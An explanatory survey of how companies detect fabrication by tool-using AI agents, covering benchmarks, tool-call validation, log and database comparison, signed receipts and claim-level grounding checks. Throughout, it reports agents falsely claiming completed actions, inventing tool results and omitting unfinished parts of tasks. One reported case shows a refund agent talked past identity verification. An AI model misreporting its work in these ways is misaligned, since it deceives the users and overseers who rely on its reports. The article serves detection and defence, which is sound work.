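# Hallucination Detection and Self-Critique Scoring for AI Agents in Companies

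## What is fabrication in an agent's work, and where can it be checked?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to write new text. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which work in steps, ask other software to look up or change records, read what comes back and report what they did. Some reports contain a figure that no software returned or describe an action that never took place. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication, meaning content presented as fact that neither the evidence available to the agent nor the world supports.

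Hallucination detection means finding fabrication in an agent's work. Some checks are ordinary programs that compare a value with a rule or a record. Others use a language model to grade the output, often the same model that produced it. A self-critique score is a number that a model gives its own output. A company can use it to decide whether to release the output, return it for another try or send it to a person. How much a company can trust these checks depends first on what kinds of fabrication occur and where in the agent's work they can be checked.

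### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In one task, somewhat simplified here, a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a water bottle from order W2890441. The agent has instructions, a policy document and a few tools, which are pieces of software it can call. It sends a tool call with the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. The tool result shows a one-litre steel bottle that cost $54.04, was paid for by credit card and has been delivered. The agent tells the customer what it is about to do and waits for a yes. It then calls the refund tool with the order number, the item number and the card, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that $54.04 is on its way back to the card.

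*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the shop's policy, which requires the agent to wait for a yes before any return. The policy also prohibits the agent from making up information that neither the user nor the tools provided.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of an agent's work as a thought, an action and an observation, in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The trajectory is the full record, from the instructions to the final answer. In τ-bench, the customer cannot see the exchange between the agent and its tools, and so has only the closing message to rely on. A checker can see the trajectory, and sometimes the shop's database as well.

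### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the evidence

An agent's statement is grounded when the documents and tool results in front of it support the statement. Suppose a bottle cost $45.04, but a clerk mistyped the price as $54.04. An agent that looks up the price and reports $54.04 is wrong, but its statement is grounded. If the lookup returned no price and the agent wrote $54.04 because similar bottles often cost about that much, the statement would be ungrounded even if it happened to be correct.

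*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this distinction factuality and faithfulness, while *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls it extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination. The distinction determines what a checker needs. Comparing the answer with the trajectory can expose the guessed price but not the mistyped one, which only a source outside the trajectory, such as a bank statement, could expose. In company work, the evidence at hand usually matters more than outside sources, because no model can have learned the state of a particular customer's order in training and can only know it from a tool result.

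A fabricated step also differs from a merely bad one. If the agent miscounts the days and refunds the bottle after the return period has ended, it has reasoned badly but invented nothing. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. Liu and colleagues, however, sort hallucinations into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) and include arithmetic errors among them. Because benchmarks often define hallucination differently, readers should check the definitions before comparing rates.

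### Four kinds of fabrication

Qiu and colleagues built HaluCheck, a benchmark of more than 42,000 examples in English and Chinese. For the agent part, they had language models insert errors into real trajectories and sorted the errors into three types.

In a *planning* hallucination, the agent invents a premise and bases its next steps on it. The refund agent might reason that the customer is a premium member and so may keep the bottle, although there is no record of a membership.

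A *tool-use* hallucination is a call that names an invented tool, contains an invented or misplaced argument, or passes an input that does not fit the task. A call to a nonexistent "instant refund" tool will fail, but a call with a plausible item number that the agent never looked up may go through and refund the wrong item. Qiu and colleagues concentrated on these less obvious errors because the rules built into agent software often catch the obvious ones.

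In a *perception* hallucination, the plan and the call are sound, but the agent misreads, omits or distorts the result. For example, the lookup shows that the shop has already refunded $20, but the agent refunds the full price. Zhang and colleagues give a worse case from a simulated workplace. An agent tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's, but the switch failed. The screen plainly showed the old chat, yet the agent sent the first colleague a password meant for the second.

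Damaged tool results can lead to the same error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Google's gemini-2.5-flash with tools that never returned a usable value. Under the standard instructions, the model reported the failure correctly when the result carried an error status. When the status read "ok" but the value was blacked out, it misrepresented the outcome in 45.3% of cases. A response counted as a misrepresentation if it stated a value, whether invented or copied from the damaged field, or if it declined with a made-up reason. An agent would make this error if the bottle's price came back as a string of garbage characters and it still told the customer $54.04.

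HaluCheck's inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit but report that scores on the two kinds of error are correlated. Even on the inserted errors, the best of fourteen models judged only about 72% of the English trajectories correctly.

The three types leave out the *false report of an action*, which companies have particular reason to fear. For example, an agent writes that a refund is on its way when it never called the refund tool, or called it and got an error. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, classifies this as "execution hallucination". *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, has separate labels for an action that does not appear in the record and for a claim of success that the evidence contradicts.

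Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claim success, using 9,876 public trajectories from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench. The trajectories came from eight model families and included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent ended by claiming a success that the database did not show in 47% of failed shop trajectories and 45% of failed airline trajectories, or roughly one in ten of all conversations. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the results independently, this happened in 3% of failed trajectories, though telecom differs from the shop tasks in other ways too. Advani identified false claims by searching closing messages for set phrases, a rough method that nonetheless agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

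Somewhat newer models also fabricate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query allowance during a mailbox clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX, handling a shopping return much like the refund above, met authentication errors and invented both tool results and return identifiers. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often agents fabricate. In a subtler case from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted, abandoned the removals the user had also asked for, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. A checker that tested each stated action against the record would have found them all true. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 679 reports (10.3%) concerned an agent that misstated its own actions.

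An agent's later steps can build on a fabrication. Liu and colleagues trace a wrong result to the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the result right. In the case of the invented premium membership, that step is the agent's first thought. Everything after it can look correct, since the refund call is valid, the confirmation is real, and the closing message accurately describes a refund that the shop should not have made. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports an agent that announced a flight booking it had never verified and then added two "confirmed" flights to a real calendar, where the user would have good reason to believe them.

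### Why models fabricate

Models fabricate partly because of how developers train and grade them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and many of them appear only once in the training text. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage is at least about the share that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

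Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If the test deducts *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

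Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows that the usual grading by accuracy can favor a model that makes far more errors. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

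These arguments concern facts recalled from memory, not facts such as a price in a tool result. The argument about grading applies to agents more readily than the argument about rare facts does. τ-bench gives zero both to an agent that admits it could not make a refund and to one that falsely says it did. Sethi and colleagues find the same problem in tool-use benchmarks generally. It is reasonable to infer that such grading helps cause false reports, though none of these papers tests this. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts other causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or when the model is running.

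### A case from consulting

In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the government had paid for a report (Newsday, 2025). According to Paoli's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, the 237-page document for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors because the report credited a law professor at the university with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. A revised version removed the false material and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a commercial language-model service. Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations stood.

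Neither article describes an agent calling tools, and the press called the errors "apparent" or "alleged" products of AI. Still, a search of a library catalogue would have exposed the fabricated book before delivery, but an outside reader found it after the department had put the report on its website.

### Where a check can sit

An agent's work can be checked for fabrication at several points before the agent finishes. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) presents software components from IBM Research that attach to an agent at fixed points, including before a tool call, after a tool result and before the final response. The same components can also run over stored trajectories after the work is done.

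Only a check made before the tool call can stop the refund from being paid. Software around the agent can hold the call and verify that the tool exists, that the item number appears in the order and that the policy allows the refund. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such software, lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval as possible gates.

A check after a tool returns its result can catch a garbled price or an unnoticed error while the agent still has time to try again. A check before the answer is sent can compare the whole message with the whole trajectory and find a misread price or a half-finished task. By then the agent may already have issued a refund, so this check protects only what the customer reads.

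If the agent never calls the refund tool, the checks on that tool's calls and results never run. The false report can first be detected in the agent's closing message.

Checks on logged work come too late to help the customer, but they can use evidence that wasn't available earlier, especially the final state of the database. τ-bench grades agents this way, by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. Yao and colleagues note that an agent would still pass if it made the right refund without waiting for the customer to agree.

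### Measuring a checker

In a hypothetical example, the refund agent writes 1,000 closing messages, 100 of them faulty. A checker flags 70 of the faulty messages and 90 of the 900 sound ones. A *miss* is a faulty output that the checker passes, so the miss rate is 30%. A *false alarm* is a sound output that it flags, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, which here is 70 out of 160, or 44%. Precision falls as faults become rarer, even if the checker's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same.

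Many checkers give a score rather than a verdict, and they are usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random sound output gets a better score than a random faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three sound messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two faulty ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the sound message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on any cut-off, so a company cannot use it to choose one.

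The same error can be called a false positive in one paper and a false negative in another, because papers differ on which result they count as positive. Papers about detectors usually count a flag as the positive result, as *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) does. Papers about "verifiers", models that approve or reject a solution, often count acceptance instead, as in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025).

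| Message | Checker's verdict | Count | If a flag is positive | If acceptance is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Flag | 70 | True positive | True negative |
| Faulty | Pass (a miss) | 30 | False negative | False positive |
| Sound | Flag (a false alarm) | 90 | False positive | False negative |
| Sound | Pass | 810 | True negative | True positive |

So Lu and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, which is a miss as defined above. They also use "precision" differently, to mean the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Here that share is 810 out of 840, so the checker whose flags are right 44% of the time has a precision of 96%.

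## How are tool calls and tool results validated?

Ordinary code can find some faults in a tool call before the call runs. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, its arguments and the type of value each argument takes. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks calls against the schema using three rules: the tool must exist, the call must include every required argument and no undefined ones, and each value must have the right type, such as text or a whole number.

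A fourth rule checks the identifiers in a call against the trajectory. The refund agent can learn an order number only from the customer or from a tool result, so code can search both for every identifier in a call and hold the call if any identifier is missing. The table applies the four rules to faulty versions of the refund call for the water bottle.

| Fault in the refund call | Tool exists? | Arguments complete and typed? | Identifiers seen earlier? |
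|---|---|---|---|
| Names an "instant refund" tool that the shop does not have | No | – | – |
| Leaves out the card | Yes | No | – |
| Contains an invented item number in the right format | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains the number of another item in the same order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last call passes every rule and refunds the wrong item.

Developers can also prevent malformed calls by restricting the model's output to text that fits the schema, but a well-formed call can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this restriction on a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models in the test wrote valid calls every time without the restriction, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

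Searching the trajectory works for identifiers because they are distinctive and agents copy them whole, but it is less reliable for other numbers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld answers on 62 tasks. In a run without the monitor, the agent had got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so the monitor mostly withheld good answers. This was partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as numbers that needed a source.

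The same monitor had a simpler rule, which withheld the answer after a second failed call. Gurram first scored the runs by matching words in the answer against a description of the task. By that measure, this rule did much better, and 85% of the tasks it stopped were ones the agent had got wrong. But when the runs were rescored against the correct tool results, the monitor as a whole did worse than withholding answers at random.

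Another remedy is to stop asking the agent for identifiers. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes tools that accept a phrase such as "downtown branch", search for the matching record and return the candidates if several fit. Pan and Hou compared these tools with conventional ones on 50 tasks in a work-order system, using the model MiniMax-M2.7. With the new tools, errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2 and completed tasks rose from 32 to 44, but the average task took 48% longer and used 37% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The new tools also previewed changes, suggested next steps and explained errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the way they handled identifiers.

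### Judging a call before it runs

To catch the refund of the wrong item, a checker has to understand what the customer asked for. SPARC, a component of IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, adds LLM judges to the rule checks for this purpose. As Wright and colleagues describe it, SPARC receives the conversation, the tool specifications and the proposed call, and examines the call in three ways:

1. Rules look for nonexistent tools, unknown or missing arguments, wrong types and other breaches of the schema.
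2. One or more LLM judges assess whether the tool suits the request, whether the conversation supports each value, whether any value looks invented and whether the agent has skipped a necessary earlier step.
3. A final check looks for mismatched formats and units, such as a date in the wrong order, and converts them where the tool's specification requires it.

If SPARC rejects the call, the call does not run. SPARC returns the problem, the evidence and a suggested correction to the agent, which tries again. In the refund example, a judge could detect that the customer had asked about the bottle and not the other item, or had not yet said yes.

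Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks in τ-bench with GPT-4o. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 0.470 to 0.485, and the share of tasks the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 0.260 to 0.300. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, so these gains amount to three more successful attempts out of 200 and two more tasks completed every time. Differences that small could easily be chance. The test measured only task success, not how many sound calls SPARC rejected or how many faulty ones it let through.

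The GPT-4o result is a poor guide to what SPARC would add today, because GPT-4o is an old model, released in May 2024. Current models may make fewer of the near misses that SPARC repairs, but they may also judge calls better. Wright and colleagues label the setup "self-reflection", which suggests GPT-4o was judging its own calls.

LLM judges can misjudge even a single argument in a tool call. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gives the example of a call to change an alarm, where the correct time was 17:00 and a real model had written 15:00. Two of four judges accepted both times, one accepted only the correct time and one accepted only the wrong one. All four judged correctly once they also received a reference explaining what the value should be. In another example, the correct value was the tool's own default, "Not specified", and all four judges rejected it, even when the prompt stated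 the default. These examples come from a small group of arguments that fit particular criteria, so they don't show how often judges fail. They do show that a benchmark that supplies a reference can overstate how accurate a judge would be without one, as when a company checks a live refund.

### Fixing the order of the steps

Some decisions don't need to be left to a model. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test of an early refund agent at Salesforce, a business-software company. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

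Salesforce turned the process into a graph of fixed steps. Within each step, the model still has some freedom, such as how to ask politely for an order number. But the refund step starts only after a verification function, written in ordinary code, returns success. The customer can no longer persuade the model to skip the check because the model no longer controls that decision. Mui doesn't recommend coding the whole conversation this way, since rigid decision trees fail when a customer phrases something unexpectedly.

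The same design would suit the shop's rule that the agent must wait for the customer to say yes. Code can hold the refund until the customer presses a confirmation button, but if the customer types "sure, I suppose so" instead, a model still has to decide whether that counts as a yes. Pan and Hou's system also uses fixed rules to check whether the agent's role may use a tool and on which records. For example, a store manager's agent can search only the tickets of that manager's stores.

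Mui gives no failure rates from before or after the change, so the argument for fixed steps is based on how they work. Fixed steps ensure that a check runs before the refund, but the check may test the wrong thing, and the model still writes the closing message.

### Checking what the tool returned

A correct tool call can still fail without an obvious error. For example, a web service may return the status code "200 OK", which means that the request succeeded, with a body that reads "Service under maintenance". Agents often treat such a response as a real answer, much as gemini-2.5-flash did with the blacked-out values in Sethi and colleagues' tests.

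Silent Error Review, another component of IBM's toolkit, gives a language model the user's request, the tool's response and, optionally, the tool's specification. The model labels the request accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished, and the agent can then retry or report the failure. Wright and colleagues tested the component on database queries from the benchmark LiveAPIBench. Averaged over the parts of the benchmark, it nearly doubled a measure of success that gives credit for partially accomplished queries, which doesn't mean that twice as many were fully answered. The agent also needed fewer steps.

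An empty result is difficult to validate. Wright and colleagues list "No results found" among the texts that can hide a failure, but it is also the correct response when a customer has no orders. The reviewer has to judge from the request which case applies. If it mistakes a correct empty result for a failure, the agent will search again for something that doesn't exist.

A model may also pick the wrong line from a long tool response. A customer's order history, for example, might run to hundreds of lines of JSON, a common text format for structured data, with several prices for each item. IBM's JSON Processor prompts the model to write a short Python function that finds the required value, then runs the function and adds only the result to the agent's context. For the refund, the function would look up order W2890441, find the bottle by its item number and return the price paid.

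Wright and colleagues report that writing code to extract the answer from a tool's response improved performance by an average of 16% across 15 models on about 1,300 queries, compared with asking each model to read the answer from the response. In the underlying study, *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of method changed performance by 3% to 50%. The best method depended on the size and type of the response and on the reasoning required, so writing code is not always better. A function that returns the list price when the customer paid a sale price will also repeat that mistake every time, though an engineer can read the function and find it.

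### Comparing the report with the log

The checks so far don't apply when an agent reports a refund without calling the refund tool. But the software that runs the tools keeps a log that the model can't alter. If the agent reports a refund in its closing message, a checker can search that log for a successful refund call with the right order number.

Gurram measured how often agents report results without making any tool call. The study tested 13 models, all now old, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, because the study identified cases by applying simple rules to the logs, and the rules missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

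Much of the fault lay in the software around the models. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same text, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 cases in which a proprietary model made no call. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of tasks with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A company can remove this source of fabrication by rejecting any answer that arrives with a call that has not yet run.

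People can also miss these fabrications if they see only the answer and a description of the task. Three annotators labelled 100 of Gurram's trajectories and agreed closely. Gurram's validator, a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned, disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. The recomputed results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

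Code can easily find a tool call in a log, but it can't easily recognise a claim in free text, because an agent can announce a refund in many different ways. One solution is to give the log evidence to an LLM judge. Laskar, Singh and colleagues did this at Dialpad, a business-communications company, in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026). They derived 500 test scenarios from workflows found in about 350,000 real customer-support transcripts, and ran 17 models on them with simulated tools.

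A rule-based program first checked whether the agent had called every required tool, whether it had recovered after calling any tool it did not have, and whether the conversation had reached an end. Five LLM judges then received the conversation and the results of these checks. Among other things, each judge had to flag any "hallucinated action", meaning a claim to have done something in the real world without a matching successful tool call. If no transfer tool was available, the instructions exclude announcements such as "I'm connecting you with a representative", because an agent can make a handoff just by saying so. They also exclude calls that visibly fail, which count as tool-use errors.

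*HINTBench* (2026) labels a failed tool call and a later false report about it as separate faults. If an agent tries to edit a record without permission, the attempt is one fault. If the tool returns a permission error and the agent then says it made the edit, the false report is a second fault. The benchmark's other examples of false reports include an agent saying it submitted an order that is still a draft, and an agent saying it uploaded five files when two of them failed. A checker that only looks for a call to the upload tool would miss the last case, so it also has to read the result.

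Laskar and colleagues found that agents passed rule checks far more often than they satisfied the judges. Ministral-8B passed the rule checks in 86.8% of conversations but passed the judges' full assessment in only 10.8% on average. GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, scored 90.6% and 45.0%. The judges also assessed how well the agent followed the workflow and the company's restrictions, so the gap does not measure fabrication, and the paper gives no separate rate for hallucinated actions. But the results do show that a company learns little from knowing that an agent called the right tools.

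Pass rates depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 33.8% when GPT-5.5 judged its conversations and 58.6% when Gemma-4-31B did. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which judge was more accurate.

Coding agents leave detailed logs, which makes their claims easier to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with these logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files for text but never run a test. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. Other agents gave counts, such as the number of files modified, that their logs did not support.

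### Comparing the database before and after

A log records the agent's tool calls and the results, while the database shows what actually changed. *Agent-Diff* compares copies of the database from before and after a task, lists every record the agent added, deleted or altered, and checks that list against the changes the task called for. Its 224 tasks run on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

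Any other change fails the task, except changes to fields that the method explicitly ignores, such as the time of the last update. In the refund example, the list should contain a payment of $54.04 to the customer's card and a new status for the order. If the agent also changed the customer's address, it would fail even though the refund was right. The method doesn't check which steps the agent took, so an agent that takes an unusual but valid route still passes.

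In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create a "hub", a shared set of files in Box. Box had released the programming interface for hubs only in July 2025, and without the documentation the model tried a different feature called collections. It received an empty response, found only a "Favorites" collection, and still reported success. The comparison of the two copies shows no hub. With the documentation in its prompt, the model created the hub, added the files and checked the contents. Across the nine models in the benchmark, the share of trajectories with a hallucination, as labelled by an LLM judge, was 21.2 percentage points lower with documentation.

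A benchmark specifies in advance what should change in the database, but a company usually can't because a customer's request could lead to a refund, an exchange or a refusal. Other people and programs also change a live database while the agent works, so a list of all changes would include theirs. It is more practical to check only for the changes the agent claims to have made. If the agent claims to have refunded $54.04 on order W2890441, software can look for exactly that payment.

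*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) uses such a check as a gate. The software accepts an agent's completion report only after it has observed the promised state for itself. If the state doesn't appear within 30 seconds, the software waits longer or calls the agent again. It does this for at most three cycles and two minutes, then ends the task as unverified. In one set of runs under normal conditions without the gate, agents made 21 false completion reports. A verified report can still become false later, for example if a bank reverses a refund, and the paper counts those cases separately.

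Pan and Hou describe a similar check, in which a tool rereads a record after changing it and compares it with the request. Only 13 of their 85 tools include this check, mostly those with riskier actions. Rereading takes time, and a tool that only looks something up makes no change to verify.

### Receipts and provenance

Logs and databases can show that a refund took place, but a closing message may contain a dozen claims, each resting on a different tool result. Receipts link the claims to the results. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presents a system called NabaOS that works as follows:

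1. The agent asks for a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it.
2. The software writes a receipt with an identifying number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names and prices. The receipt also contains a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one.
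4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim by its source, such as a tool result, an inference or an empty search, and gives the receipt's number.
5. A program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If the agent reports a refund it never made, it has no receipt to cite. If it tells the customer they have no other orders, the program checks that the search returned nothing. The program adds a warning to any claim without evidence, and to the entire answer if the model leaves out the labels. Claude supplied the labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%.

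Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of them with an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and on invented web sources (78.4%). The false-alarm rate was 4%, and the check added less than 15 milliseconds to a response.

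Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error are equally common in the test, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 87%. Most of the inserted errors contradict something that a receipt records, such as a count or a name, which favours this method over the alternatives in the comparison. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

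The design also has a gap. According to the paper, altering the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature in its listing doesn't cover that number or the extracted facts. It does cover the hash of the output, so a careful checker could recompute the number and the facts from the stored output. For a company that controls its own logs, the signature matters less than keeping the record where the model can't alter it. Signing is more useful when receipts pass between organisations or when an auditor needs to know that nobody has edited them.

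A genuine receipt can also support the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid citation and a valid log can come from different runs or different versions of a document. An agent might cite a real lookup of the bottle's price from last week, before the shop changed the price. Their receipts therefore link the exact words of the claim to the supporting passage, the steps that led to the claim and the version of the source the agent saw.

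Tools can supply some of this information. In Pan and Hou's design, each tool response includes the evidence behind it, such as the record that matched "downtown branch" and how closely it matched. It also includes a confidence score, based 30% on the tool author's estimate and 70% on how often the tool's last 100 calls succeeded. Tools with a score above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time and those below 0.6 succeeded 48%, although humans checked the scores on only 20 tasks. The score describes the tool's general record, so it can't show that a particular price is wrong.

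### Faults that pass these checks

A tool call can pass validation and still not do what the customer needs. For example, if a customer has bought two bottles in separate orders, the agent might look up the wrong order. Both order numbers are in the customer's profile, so the call passes the identifier check. The lookup succeeds, and every item number and price that follows comes from a real tool result with a valid receipt. If the agent then refunds the wrong order, the database will show the refund it claims to have made, so checking the database won't reveal the mistake either.

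Gurram tested how agents respond to this kind of error. The test software replaced one argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number. The agent could notice the mistake only from the result. Gurram ran seven models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, on the same tasks with and without the change, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Among the pairs in which the agent's calls ran without any validation error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

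In more than half of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. Newer models may be more likely to notice a result for the wrong city. A panel of three LLM judges compared the answers with descriptions of the tasks and put the increase at only 2.5 points, so a company relying on them would have missed most of the increase.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". Each of those actions appears in the record. But the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. Of the unfaithful claims the paper classifies, 69.3% overstate the success of the task in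 some way. To catch them, a checker has to compare the work with what the user wanted, since the actions themselves are real.

Most of these checks also miss cases where an agent misreads a correct result, unless a receipt records the value it misread. The next section covers comparing claims with evidence. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations during a tool call are another option, discussed with uncertainty signals in the section after that.

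Finally, the tool may return wrong data, such as the clerk's mistyped price, and the receipt will still be valid. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims the system marked "Fully Verified" were false, mostly for this reason.

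## How well can an agent's claims be checked against the evidence it gathered?

Software can look for one particular payment in a database, but a closing message contains other statements too. A more general check compares every statement in the message with the evidence in the trajectory:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. For each claim, find the tool result or passage that bears on it.
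3. Classify the claim as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or absent from it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

The third step is natural language inference, a long-standing task in language research. A passage *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

Suppose the refund agent looks up order W2890441, never calls the refund tool, and writes: "Your order contained a one-litre steel bottle, which has been delivered. You paid $54.04 by credit card. I have refunded the full amount."

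| Claim | Evidence in the trajectory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The order contained a one-litre steel bottle | Order lookup | Supported |
| The bottle has been delivered | Order lookup | Supported |
| The customer paid $54.04 by credit card | Order lookup | Supported |
| The agent has refunded the full amount | None | Absent |

Three of the four claims are supported, so the answer scores 0.75. If the agent added six more true details, such as the bottle's colour and the delivery date, the score would rise to 0.9 even though the false claim about the refund would still be in the message. The average gives the refund the same weight as the bottle's colour, although the refund is the only thing the customer asked for.

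A stricter rule rejects the answer if any claim fails, but it raises more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 19% of sound answers with four claims and 46% of those with twelve. It makes more sense to require support for every claim about an action and average the scores for the rest.

Missing evidence also means different things for different claims. An agent can issue a refund only by calling a tool, so if it claims to have issued one and the trajectory contains no such call, the claim is false. If the agent says that steel bottles keep water cold for a day, with no tool result to support it, the trajectory shows only that the agent didn't learn this from a tool, and the statement may well be true.

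### FActScore and RAGTruth

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure the accuracy of long texts. It breaks a text into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that a reference source supports. "Einstein was born in Germany in 1879" contains two such facts, the country and the year, which the method scores separately.

Qiu and colleagues used this approach while designing HaluCheck, to find out which kinds of detail models get wrong when they write from memory. Numbers and dates were among the worst. Models whose own Chinese descriptions scored higher on FActScore were also better at locating false passages in other Chinese text (a correlation of 0.83). They suggest that both tasks depend on remembered facts, which don't help a model check the price on a customer's order.

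RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) is a dataset of about 18,000 model responses, labelled by comparing them with the material the model was given rather than with an outside reference source. The models answered questions, summarised documents or described structured data, and the labels mark the individual words that the material doesn't support. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and a model writes an answer from them. Developers have since trained checkers on RAGTruth, but it contains no tool calls.

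### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

Either an LLM judge or a trained classifier can give the verdicts. The classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of supported and unsupported text.

Microsoft used a classifier for the groundedness detector it announced in *Detect and Mitigate Ungrounded Model Outputs* (2024). It explained that applications that asked a language model whether an answer was grounded had missed too many ungrounded claims. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it concerns models from early 2024.

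Classifiers are generally cheaper and faster than LLM judges. Google designed its grounding check to respond in under half a second, so that a chatbot can use it on every reply. In AgentHallu, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, an LLM judge read an average of 6,312 tokens to assess one trajectory of about eight steps. When the judge received the trajectory one step at a time and gave a verdict after each, the average rose to 17,514.

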